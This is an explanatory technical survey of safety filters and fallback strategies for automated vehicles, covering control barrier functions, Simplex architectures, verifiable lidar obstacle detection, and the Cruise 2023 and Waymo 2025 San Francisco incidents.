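
A single backup manoeuvre may stop working when the road changes. On ice that limits acceleration in any direction to 2 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop but can change lanes within about 53. If the car is 70 metres from an obstacle and the next lane is free, a filter that simulates only braking will find no safe manoeuvre.

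Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, propose a filter, PL-CBF, that simulates a whole library of manoeuvres in parallel at every step:

1. It predicts the car's path under each manoeuvre for a limited time and discards those that violate a safety constraint.
2. For each remaining manoeuvre, it computes which commands satisfy the corresponding barrier condition.
3. It selects the manoeuvre that leaves the largest set of permitted commands.
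4. It solves one quadratic program to find the command in that set closest to the planner's.

Choosing the largest set keeps the number of programs at one, but it can cause a false intervention, because a manoeuvre with a smaller set might have allowed the planner's command unchanged.

PL-CBF also weakens the guarantee. Kim and colleagues reserve the term "backup policy" for a manoeuvre that provably ends in a set where the system can stay safe forever. The manoeuvres in their library need not meet this requirement, and one may pass even if it leads to a crash just after the period the filter checks. The next sensor reading may also reveal an obstacle that rules out every manoeuvre, in which case the filter falls back on a contingency command. Kim and colleagues prove permanent safety only for libraries of true backup policies that meet further conditions.

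One of the five simulation studies covered highway driving with abrupt changes in grip. PL-CBF failed less often than the comparison filters and took a few milliseconds to compute on average. The hardware tests used a small wheeled robot among pedestrians and a quadrotor among virtual obstacles, so the evidence for road cars comes only from simulation.

### What correction costs compared with switching

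A correcting filter gives passengers a smoother ride than a switching filter and preserves more of the planner's driving, but it depends more on its model of the car. A switching filter uses the model to decide when to brake, and if its fallback then brakes fully, the car can't brake any harder. A correcting filter also uses the model to decide how hard to brake. It may keep the car close to the safety limit for minutes at a time, where a small error in the model can use up the remaining margin.

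A correcting filter also needs an answer from the solver before the next command is due. A switching filter can have its fallback command ready, but a solver may take too long or find no solution to its quadratic program. Some designers let the solver violate a condition at a high penalty, which always produces a command but not necessarily a safe one. Xu and colleagues use such penalties only to find a candidate, which a separate check tests against the exact conditions. If the candidate still fails after up to three repairs, the car follows the backup policy. The proof therefore depends on the check and the backup policy, and a poor solver only makes the ride rougher. Engineers still have to guarantee that the check finishes on time.

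Corrections can also hide a bad planner. A switching filter makes faults obvious because the car brakes hard, but a correcting filter may adjust almost every command without anyone in the car noticing. Engineers should therefore record how often the filter changes commands and by how much.

### When the model is wrong

The first test of a barrier filter on a full-size road vehicle showed how much the filter depends on its model of the vehicle. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports the test, which used a heavy truck without a trailer. A human driver steered while the truck followed a virtual vehicle, replayed from a recording, that braked hard. The filter always kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck, because the brakes responded with a delay.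 The truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to 4 metres per second squared.

Alan and colleagues then added a term that makes the truck brake earlier and harder. Five of nine settings kept the required distance in all three of their runs. With the added term, the truck also followed 4.3 to 25.4 metres farther back in normal driving, depending on the setting. The mathematical guarantee was weaker than these results. Even the best guarantee among the five successful settings allows the gap to fall 4.4 metres short of the required distance. Because that distance is only 2 metres when both vehicles are standing still, the guarantee does not rule out a collision.

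Grip is another source of error. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate which states a car can recover from, given the shape of the road and the level of grip. They used the estimate as a barrier function on a full-size electric car. At each step, the filter compares 129 commands and picks the one closest to the driver's that satisfies the barrier condition. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor on a dry test area at up to 20.8 metres per second. The filter changed 84% of his commands, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, even though accelerations came close to the limit of grip. The corners of the car could still have crossed the line, because the barrier function does not cover them.

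In simulation, the filter worked when the assumed friction coefficient was within about 0.1 of the true value. With a true value of 0.92, the car left the corridor in 43% of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too high and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. Underestimating grip can also be unsafe because, near the limit, a command designed for a slippery road can push the car off course. In the real car, Sahin and colleagues tested only assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, so they did not check where the filter would start to fail. They also describe their neural network as uncertified, and the tests do not replace a proof.

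### Measuring the error instead of assuming it

Engineers can estimate the model's error from data with conformal calibration, a statistical method for setting a bound that new errors will rarely exceed. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a safe distance from the car ahead. The learned controllers are frozen, meaning nobody retrains them after deployment, so the filter has to handle heavier loads, slopes and weaker brakes.

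The researchers recorded 500 short transitions, compared each outcome with the model's prediction and ranked the errors by size. They used the 451st smallest error as the safety margin. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has at least a 90% chance of falling within this margin. The filter permits only commands whose predicted result satisfies the safety condition by at least the margin. An adaptive version updates the margin while the car drives.

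The 90% applies to a single step of a tenth of a second. An episode in the tests lasted up to 500 steps, so even under ideal assumptions, 50 errors per episode could exceed the bound. An error above the bound does not necessarily cause a violation, but the guarantee provides little information about a whole journey. It weakens further if driving conditions differ from those in the calibration data. For the guarantee to cover safety and not just prediction, the margin must also be large enough for the barrier function used, and the final command must satisfy the condition. Emergency braking, which takes over when no command qualifies, may not satisfy it.

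Each filter ran in 2,400 simulated episodes. An episode counted as safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds.

| Filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Barrier filter with one model | 74.4% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 88.9% |
| Adaptive conformal margin | 94.3% |
| Barrier filter with eight models | 99.0% |

None of these filters allowed a collision, so they differed only in how well they kept the required gap. A barrier filter without calibration did best. It requires each command to be safe under eight combinations of vehicle mass, slope and actuator strength. This comparison favours it, because the eight combinations include all four that the researchers tested. Calibration is more useful when engineers cannot list the possible conditions in advance. It also saved time in a separate test, where the adaptive filter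 took 21% less time per step than the eight-model filter, but the adaptive filter was safe in 161 of 180 episodes, compared with 170 for the eight-model filter. In another test, a well-chosen fixed margin did about as well as one updated during the drive. The simulator gave all the filters exact positions and speeds.

### Barrier functions that depend on a camera

A real car has to estimate those positions and speeds. *BarrierNet* (2021) introduced a barrier filter that is the last layer of a neural network. Engineers train this layer with the rest of the network, so the network learns how strict the barrier condition should be in each situation. The first tests covered simulated merging and robot navigation.

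*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines this layer with a network that drives from camera images. In simulated obstacle avoidance, the crash rate was 53% without the barrier layer and 28% with it. When the layer received the obstacle's true position instead of the network's estimate, the rate fell to 3%, so perception errors caused most of the crashes that the layer had not prevented. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last 3% to possible errors in the vehicle model and to what happens between the filter's checks.

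They also drove a full-size Lexus on a snowy test site. For safety, most of the obstacles were virtual, and only a few trials used real parked cars. The barrier layer steered the car around an obstacle that the network alone would have hit, but they compared individual trajectories and did not measure a crash rate. The design lacks the independence of a Simplex filter, because the same network proposes the command and estimates where the obstacle is.

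## Detecting obstacles that the learned system misses

Any filter that takes its obstacle positions from the learned perception network inherits that network's mistakes. If the network misses a van 20 metres ahead, the monitor calculates the stopping distance correctly, finds no obstacle within it and approves the planner's command. The safety proof is still valid, but it applies only if the road is actually empty.

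In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car following another in 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All the controllers used RSS to decide when to brake. All 54 runs were safe when the controllers received true positions from the simulator. When the positions came from two neural networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, 45 runs ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. All nine safe runs were in clear weather. The researchers chose the other five kinds of weather to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary driving would fail. But only the source of the positions differed between the two sets of runs, so perception caused all 45 failures.

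A car can crash even when the learned system misses an obstacle only briefly. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports simulations of a car with rule-based emergency braking. A neural network detected objects using data from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. With normal detections, the car never hit the vehicle it was following on the highway. When that vehicle vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The vehicle had reappeared before these crashes, but the software treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 12 metres.

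One remedy is to correct the network's estimate. Miao and her co-authors trained another network to predict the range of true states that could have caused each reading, and made the controller act on the most dangerous state in that range. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened trips by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was outside the range. The safety theorem assumes that the range always contains the true state, but on new data it did so only 91.2% of the time, so a guarantee needs a detector whose misses engineers can predict.

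### A detector with a known limit

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with four fatal crashes involving automated driving. The software did not detect a truck in one crash, a semi-trailer in another and a crash barrier in a third. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is, but it must know how far away the obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks. Bansal et al. therefore drop classification from the safety requirement. They accept any underestimate of the distance, because it only makes the car more cautious, but limit overestimates to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. The detection must also cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the car.

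An older algorithm called Depth Clustering, which uses no machine learning, can meet this simpler requirement. It works on the readings of a lidar whose beams are stacked vertically:

1. Take one column of readings and start with the lowest beam, which should hit the ground.
2. Calculate the slope of the line between each point and the one below it. This is about 0 degrees on flat ground and 90 degrees on a vertical surface.
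3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, label that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

Because each step is simple geometry, engineers can calculate which obstacles the algorithm will miss. The beams spread out with distance. If a lidar has 64 beams spaced evenly over 20 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 6 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 28 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a low obstacle far away can fit between two of them. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

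y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar, its height above the road and the settings of the algorithm. Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. Then the car will detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high from 50 metres away, but might not detect one 20 centimetres high until it is 10 metres away. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping ground, noisy distance readings and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as a car body.

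The bound holds only if each beam returns from the first solid object it hits, which may not happen in fog or smoke, or if the surface is transparent or very reflective. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. The lowest beam must reach the ground in front of the obstacle, so the bound for the main lidar tested excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps filter out noise and group the points into objects, and a mistake there could still remove a real obstacle.

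The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the bound to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found adequate detections for 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts. This result supports the analysis but is weak evidence by itself. The cases are not independent, because many show the same vehicle a fraction of a second later. Even if they were, finding no misses in 7,565 cases would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500.

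### From detection range to safe speed

A known detection range gives a maximum safe speed. A car travelling at speed v covers vL during a delay of L seconds before it brakes, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a. To stop within a detection range D, it needs

vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

With a range D of 50 metres, a delay L of 0.5 seconds and braking a of 6 metres per second squared, aL is 3 and 2aD is 600. The highest safe speed is therefore −3 + √(3² + 600), or about 21.7 metres per second (78 kilometres per hour). At that speed, the car travels 10.8 metres before it brakes and 39.2 metres while braking.

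The table uses the same delay and braking, with the values of k and b from the example above. The rows for haze and fog use a rule of thumb from *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth of its clear-air value and dense fog to a hundredth.

| Detection range | Example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Obstacle 1.1 m high, clear air | 31.8 m/s |
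| 50 m | Obstacle 0.6 m high, clear air | 21.7 m/s |
| 10 m | Obstacle 0.2 m high, or haze with a 100 m lidar | 8.4 m/s |
| 1 m | Dense fog with a 100 m lidar | 1.6 m/s |

Somebody therefore has to decide how small an obstacle the car must be able to avoid. If the car has to stop for a 20-centimetre piece of debris, this lidar limits it to 30 kilometres per hour even on a clear day.

### Braking for what the learned system missed

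Perception Simplex turns the detector into a safety filter. The learned layer drives the car, while a safety layer runs the lidar algorithm and compares the two sets of detections. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the learned layer missed, and the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, the filter brakes the car to a full stop. The filter also limits the car's speed to the value from the formula.

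The filter intervenes only when the learned layer has missed an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the learned layer doesn't detect the deer, the filter brakes. Once the learned layer detects it, the filter releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Swerving might cause a worse crash, and the filter cannot determine whether it would. Perception Simplex therefore does not protect against a planner that drives into an obstacle the learned layer has detected. The car also needs a filter that checks the planner's actions.

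Researchers tested the design in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, as the learned layer. The car started at 5 to 40 metres per second, 10 to 100 metres behind a stationary vehicle that the researchers deleted from Apollo's detections. The formula gave a safe speed of 17.7 metres per second. Below that speed, the car with the filter did as well as one that braked from the start of the run, but above it, the car with the filter had more collisions.

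That limit corresponds to a detection range of about 21 metres, although the lidar could measure up to 100 metres in clear air. The lidar had only 32 beams, and the back of the vehicle counted as an obstacle 0.75 metres high. The limit also depends on an optimistic delay of 10 milliseconds. In the researchers' measurements, the two parts of the safety layer took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds, not counting the wait for new sensor data. With a total delay of half a second, the same range would allow a speed of only 14.4 metres per second.

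### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. The learned layer usually has lane information, but safety standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues presented in May 2026, adds two links between the layers in an attempt to relax this restriction without losing the guarantee.

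When the safety layer's filter rejects an action, it sends the learned planner the constraint that the action violated, for instance the location of a missed obstacle. The planner then gets a second try before the fallback acts. Its new proposal has to pass the same check, so this feedback cannot weaken the guarantee.

The link in the other direction sends the learned layer's lane boundaries to the safety layer. The filter brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further away. This link is riskier because an error in the lane boundaries could make the filter ignore an obstacle in the car's path.

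To determine which learned outputs are safe to use, the paper draws the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. The answer depends on where a function is relative to the learned obstacle detector:

- The safety layer may use a function if no path of arrows connects it to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection is the paper's example. As long as the lanes are correct, a missed obstacle still cannot cause a crash.
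- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a step that prepares the sensor data. A single fault there could make both layers miss the same obstacle.
- The paper also excludes functions that depend on the obstacle detector, such as the planner. Using them would create a loop, which the proof does not cover.

Another theorem covers the case where lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a failure by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if no filter intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is f₁ for Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a filter. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92. The paper describes the added risk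 of Synergistic Simplex as marginal, but in this example the probability of failure is nearly triple that of Perception Simplex. The practical effect depends on how often both detectors fail together.

### What the simulations showed

The main tests used TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data, as the learned layer. They tested each filter against a parked obstacle in the car's own lane and one in the next lane, with ten runs per setting, clear weather and no other traffic. The tests in this simulator included only the link that provides lane boundaries, because TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints.

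| | Own lane: collisions per run | Own lane: routes finished | Next lane: routes finished | Next lane: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The times include only completed routes. The car never hit the obstacle in the next lane, so the filters could only delay it there. Using lane boundaries raised the completion rate from 0.1 to 0.7, a large difference even for ten runs. But the car still took 44% longer than without a filter, and three of the ten runs ended in an unnecessary stop.

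The researchers recorded TransFuser++'s commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the way, so a collision was certain unless a filter intervened. The collisions in the first row are therefore not evidence that TransFuser++ is bad at detecting parked cars. The test fairly measures how the filter responds to a complete miss, but it cannot measure how often such misses happen.

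When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both filters prevented every crash, but the car never finished its route because each run ended when the car stopped. A separate test of the link back to the planner used the nuPlan simulator and a different planner. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, because the planner had often begun to change lanes before the filter needed to brake. With a planner that reacts later, the car would still stop behind the obstacle. No test has yet combined both links in one car.

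### Moving obstacles and bad weather

Both designs guarantee safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, which has more room to stop if the obstacle is moving away. The researchers argue that this makes the designs suitable for highways with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. But a car that cuts in from the next lane may enter the path only 10 metres ahead, and the formula assumes the filter has the full detection range in which to react.

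Oncoming traffic lowers the safe speed considerably. Suppose the detection range is 50 metres and an undetected vehicle approaches at 15 metres per second. With the delay and braking from the earlier example, the car can stop before they meet only if it is travelling at 10.9 metres per second or less, half the safe speed for a stationary obstacle. Predicting every lawful movement of each detected vehicle, as online verification does, would cover this case, but it needs reliable data on speeds as well as positions. The lidar also cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked van, so occlusion needs separate precautions.

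The designs also assume that the sensors work. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the neural network uses the camera images and the safety functions use only lidar, so a camera fault cannot affect them. TransFuser++ uses both sensors, so a lidar fault could affect the learned layer and the safety layer at once. The rover's arrangement is better in this respect, but its lidar is still a single point of failure.

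Bad weather can impair several sensors at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors differ. A camera may miss an obstacle, while a lidar may report one that isn't there, because its beams reflect off particles in the air. If so, the two sensors would rarely miss the same obstacle. In Perception Simplex's attenuation model, however, thick fog absorbs so much of the beam that the lidar misses distant obstacles too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different types of sensors can reduce such shared causes of failure but not eliminate them. The car therefore has to measure visibility and slow down as its detection range shrinks.

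### One network for lanes and obstacles

The remaining assumption is that the learned lane boundaries are correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that gets its lanes wrong is already in danger. The comparison is weaker for a network like TransFuser++, which doesn't plan its path from the lane boundaries it outputs. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) shows an earlier version of the network steering into the oncoming lane while its map of the road was quite accurate. Presumably the network could also steer correctly while its lane output was wrong, and the error would become dangerous only because the safety layer used it.

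Bansal and his co-authors also state that lane and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++, which is true by their definition because neither output depends on the other. But in the graph, both outputs come from the same encoder, the part of the network that turns camera and lidar data into internal features. Jaeger and colleagues trained this encoder on several tasks together, including labelling the road and finding vehicles. The theorem prohibits the safety layer from using the encoder directly, but the encoder's faults can still reach the safety layer through the lane boundaries. If glare corrupts the shared features, the network could miss a parked car and also shift the lane boundary so that the car appears to be in the next lane. The lidar algorithm would still detect the car, but the filter would only release the accelerator.

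The theorem assumes correct lanes, so this does not contradict it, but it does make that assumption most doubtful when the filter has to act. Suppose each output is wrong in one frame out of 1,000. Both would be wrong in one frame out of a million if the errors were independent, but in about 600 if the errors had a correlation of 0.6.

No one has published a measurement of the correlation for TransFuser++, but there is evidence that networks tend to fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks separately to classify small images. Even when the networks had different designs and training data, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.6. Giving them data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, but did not make the errors independent. These networks all did the same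 task, so the figure may not apply to lanes and obstacles.

Deliberate attacks show that a disturbance can spread between tasks through shared features, although attacks are not natural faults. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested a driving network with one encoder and a separate output stage for each task, and an attack on one task also affected the others. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) suggests that a separate feature extractor for each task may be more robust, and cites a strong correlation between an attack's success and the similarity of the networks. The simulations of Synergistic Simplex could not reveal this problem because they replayed commands instead of disturbing the encoder.

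Independence would also make testing much easier. Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that two detectors miss the same obstacle in fewer than one frame out of 100 million. Testing the pair directly takes about 300 million independent frames without a joint miss. If the detectors' errors are independent, the formula in Gottschalk and colleagues requires about 37,000 error-free frames for each detector. Engineers who assume independence without checking it could therefore approve a car with several thousand times less evidence than they need.

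A separate lane detector, with its own sensor and no shared features, would make the assumption more plausible, and some production cars have separate perception systems for this reason. Engineers could also take the lanes from a map, but the car would then need an up-to-date map and an accurate position. If they keep the shared network, they should disturb its camera and lidar inputs and count how often it misses an obstacle and gets the lane wrong in the same frame. When the lane sources disagree, the filter can treat the obstacle as being in the car's own lane and brake. This restores the conservative behavior of Perception Simplex in those cases but causes some unnecessary stops.

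## Fallbacks that must do more than brake

In most of the filters described so far, the fallback brakes until the car stops. Braking keeps the car from hitting what is in front of it, but a car stopped in a motorway lane or on a tram track is still in danger, and so are the people around it. Whether and where to stop are driving decisions, and the fallback has to make them when the car's perception or judgement may have just failed.

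### Stopping, pulling over or carrying on

A fallback should bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the document in which the standards body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes its definition as a "stable stopped" condition that serves "to reduce the risk of crash". A stop in the middle of a busy road can qualify. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the risk does not have to be minimal and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

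A car that cannot continue normally can stop in its lane, pull over or carry on with reduced ability. Stopping in the lane needs little more than working brakes, but it relies on the drivers behind to stop in time. A driver who arrives at 20 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 70 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until she is 50 metres away, she will hit it at about 14 metres per second.

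Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to detect what is beside and behind it, find a gap and locate the edge of the road. Carrying on requires most of the system to work, and the car may have to slow down. Driving at 8.4 metres per second because of haze, as in the lidar example, is reasonable in a side street but dangerous on a motorway.

A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company that belonged mostly to General Motors, includes a scale that matches these options to faults.

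| Degraded state | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Keep driving until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and return to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, away from places such as junctions |
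| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The worse the fault, the less the response requires the car to do. This is sensible, but it accounts only for what the car can still do, and the right response also depends on what has just happened around the car.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (8.3 metres per second), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

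Cruise's filing includes a redacted report on the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. The car was programmed to respond to a collision according to the type of object, the place of impact and other factors. If the software had recognised a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. Instead, it registered a side impact, which triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this judgement could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane, and the software placed her beside the car.

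The second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact judgement the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not by itself have changed the response. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it was already responding as if it might have hit one, but its estimate of her location was wrong. The car stopped dragging her only because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which triggered a degraded state. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

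This manoeuvre would probably have passed most of the checks described in earlier sections, because the car moved slowly, stayed on the road and had no obstacle ahead of it. A safety proof based on gaps to other road users assumes that those gaps are still positive, so it does not apply to a person who is already under the car.

Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A remote worker might have done the same for the car, but Cruise's remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should wait briefly for such help, even if it blocks traffic, and should not move until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. Koopman suggests the designers may have had the car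 pull over instead because Cruise had been heavily criticized when its cars stranded themselves in San Francisco's streets.

Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

### A fleet waiting for confirmation

Two years later, another company's cars blocked traffic in the same city by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

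Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

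The account omits how many cars got stuck and how long they waited, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose ten remote workers serve 800 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every two hours, which makes fewer than seven requests a minute, and most cars get an answer at once. During a power cut, each car asks again after ten minutes of driving. The workers can still release only 20 cars a minute, so only 200 cars are driving at any time. The other 600 wait in the road, each for about half an hour.

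Asking a person for help is a cautious fallback for a single car, but it fails for a fleet when many cars need help for the same reason, much as redundant sensors fail together in fog. The stopped cars also get in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving certain cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat every car separately.

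The link to the remote workers can fail too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. A fallback that depends on a cellular connection needs another fallback in case that connection fails.

Waymo's main technical remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests for human checks, but it also removes some of those checks on a day when junctions are unusually confusing. Police officers were directing traffic at some of them, and a car that follows the four-way-stop rule there may drive against an officer's signal. Waymo therefore has to identify which requests were unnecessary, because cutting requests indiscriminately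 would also remove useful ones.

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, but many of the Waymo cars that stopped could have kept driving. No fixed preference for stopping or for clearing the road would have been right in both cases.

### A pullover with a second fallback behind it

Eberhart and colleagues give a formal method for combining an ambitious fallback with a modest one. In their scenario, a car in lane 1 has to cross lane 2 and stop at a chosen spot on the shoulder, lane 3. Classical RSS can keep the car from hitting anything, but it does not ensure the car gets there. Goal-aware RSS adds the destination to the rule. Its proper response is a whole manoeuvre, such as accelerating to merge in front of a neighbouring car or braking to merge behind it. Its condition describes the states from which that manoeuvre reaches the spot safely.

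The condition holds only if the other cars keep their speed. Eberhart and colleagues therefore put a second fallback behind the first, in an arrangement they call a layered Simplex:

1. The planner drives as long as the goal-aware pullover remains available, with a margin to spare.
2. When that margin runs out, the goal-aware fallback takes control and starts to pull over.
3. If another car changes its speed, or a gap becomes too short, the collision-avoiding fallback takes over. It follows classical RSS and brakes in the lane.
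4. Once the conditions hold again with a larger margin, which limits rapid switching, control passes back up.

This means a state now counts as recoverable only if the car can still reach the shoulder as well as brake in time. The monitor may therefore interrupt a planner that is driving safely but is about to miss its last chance to pull over.

### The strong and the weak guarantee

Eberhart and colleagues write each guarantee in the form

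A : [P] α [Q] : G

which means that if P is true at the start and A stays true while program α runs, then G also stays true and Q is true at the end. For the layered Simplex, written α_l, they prove two such statements.

Strong guarantee: Env ∧ Env_a : [D] α_l [Goal] : Safe

Weak guarantee: Env ∧ Env′ : [D] α_l [true] : Safe′

The symbols have these meanings:

- Env: the other cars drive between the minimum and maximum legal speeds.
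- Env_a: none of them accelerates or brakes.
- Env′: any car behind in the same lane keeps its own RSS distance.
- D: at the start, the goal-aware pullover is available with a margin.
- Goal: the car is in lane 3, at the chosen position, with speed zero.
- Safe: the gap to every car ahead in the same lane is larger than the RSS distance. Safe′ also allows it to be exactly equal.

If the other cars hold their speed, the car keeps its distance throughout and finishes at the chosen spot. If they change speed, it still keeps its distance, provided that the drivers behind keep theirs, but it may end up anywhere. This is why the weak guarantee has "true" as its final condition, which every final state satisfies.

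Both statements establish only partial correctness, meaning that they describe the final state if the manoeuvre ends but do not prove that it ends. To prove that it ends, Eberhart and colleagues add a counter or a timer that rules out endless switching.

The collision-avoiding fallback brakes in a traffic lane, and the main danger of doing so is a crash from behind. Env′ excludes such crashes through its assumption about the drivers behind. Eberhart and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the car would not be responsible for the crash. That is consistent with RSS, but it means that engineers cannot use the weak guarantee to judge whether stopping in the lane is safer than carrying on.

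Env_a is also too strict for real traffic. The monitor switches to the second fallback as soon as any of the other cars has nonzero acceleration, and human drivers vary their speed all the time. A usable version would have to tolerate small changes, and the proof for the pullover would have to account for them.

### One car brakes

The researchers tested the design in simulation, with a prototype planner from Mazda in the top layer. In one run, the self-driving car starts at 14 metres per second, and three other cars drive at 10. One is almost alongside, and the other two are 30 and 90 metres ahead. The stopping place is 180 metres down the road.

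The planner drives at first, but the goal-aware fallback soon takes over and accelerates to merge in front of the first car. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds into the run, the second car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, slowing from 10 to 8.5 metres per second and violating the constant-speed assumption. The collision-avoiding fallback takes control and brakes in lane 1. When the second car has finished braking, the goal-aware fallback regains control, and the original manoeuvre is possible again. The self-driving car merges in front of the first car and stops at the chosen spot.

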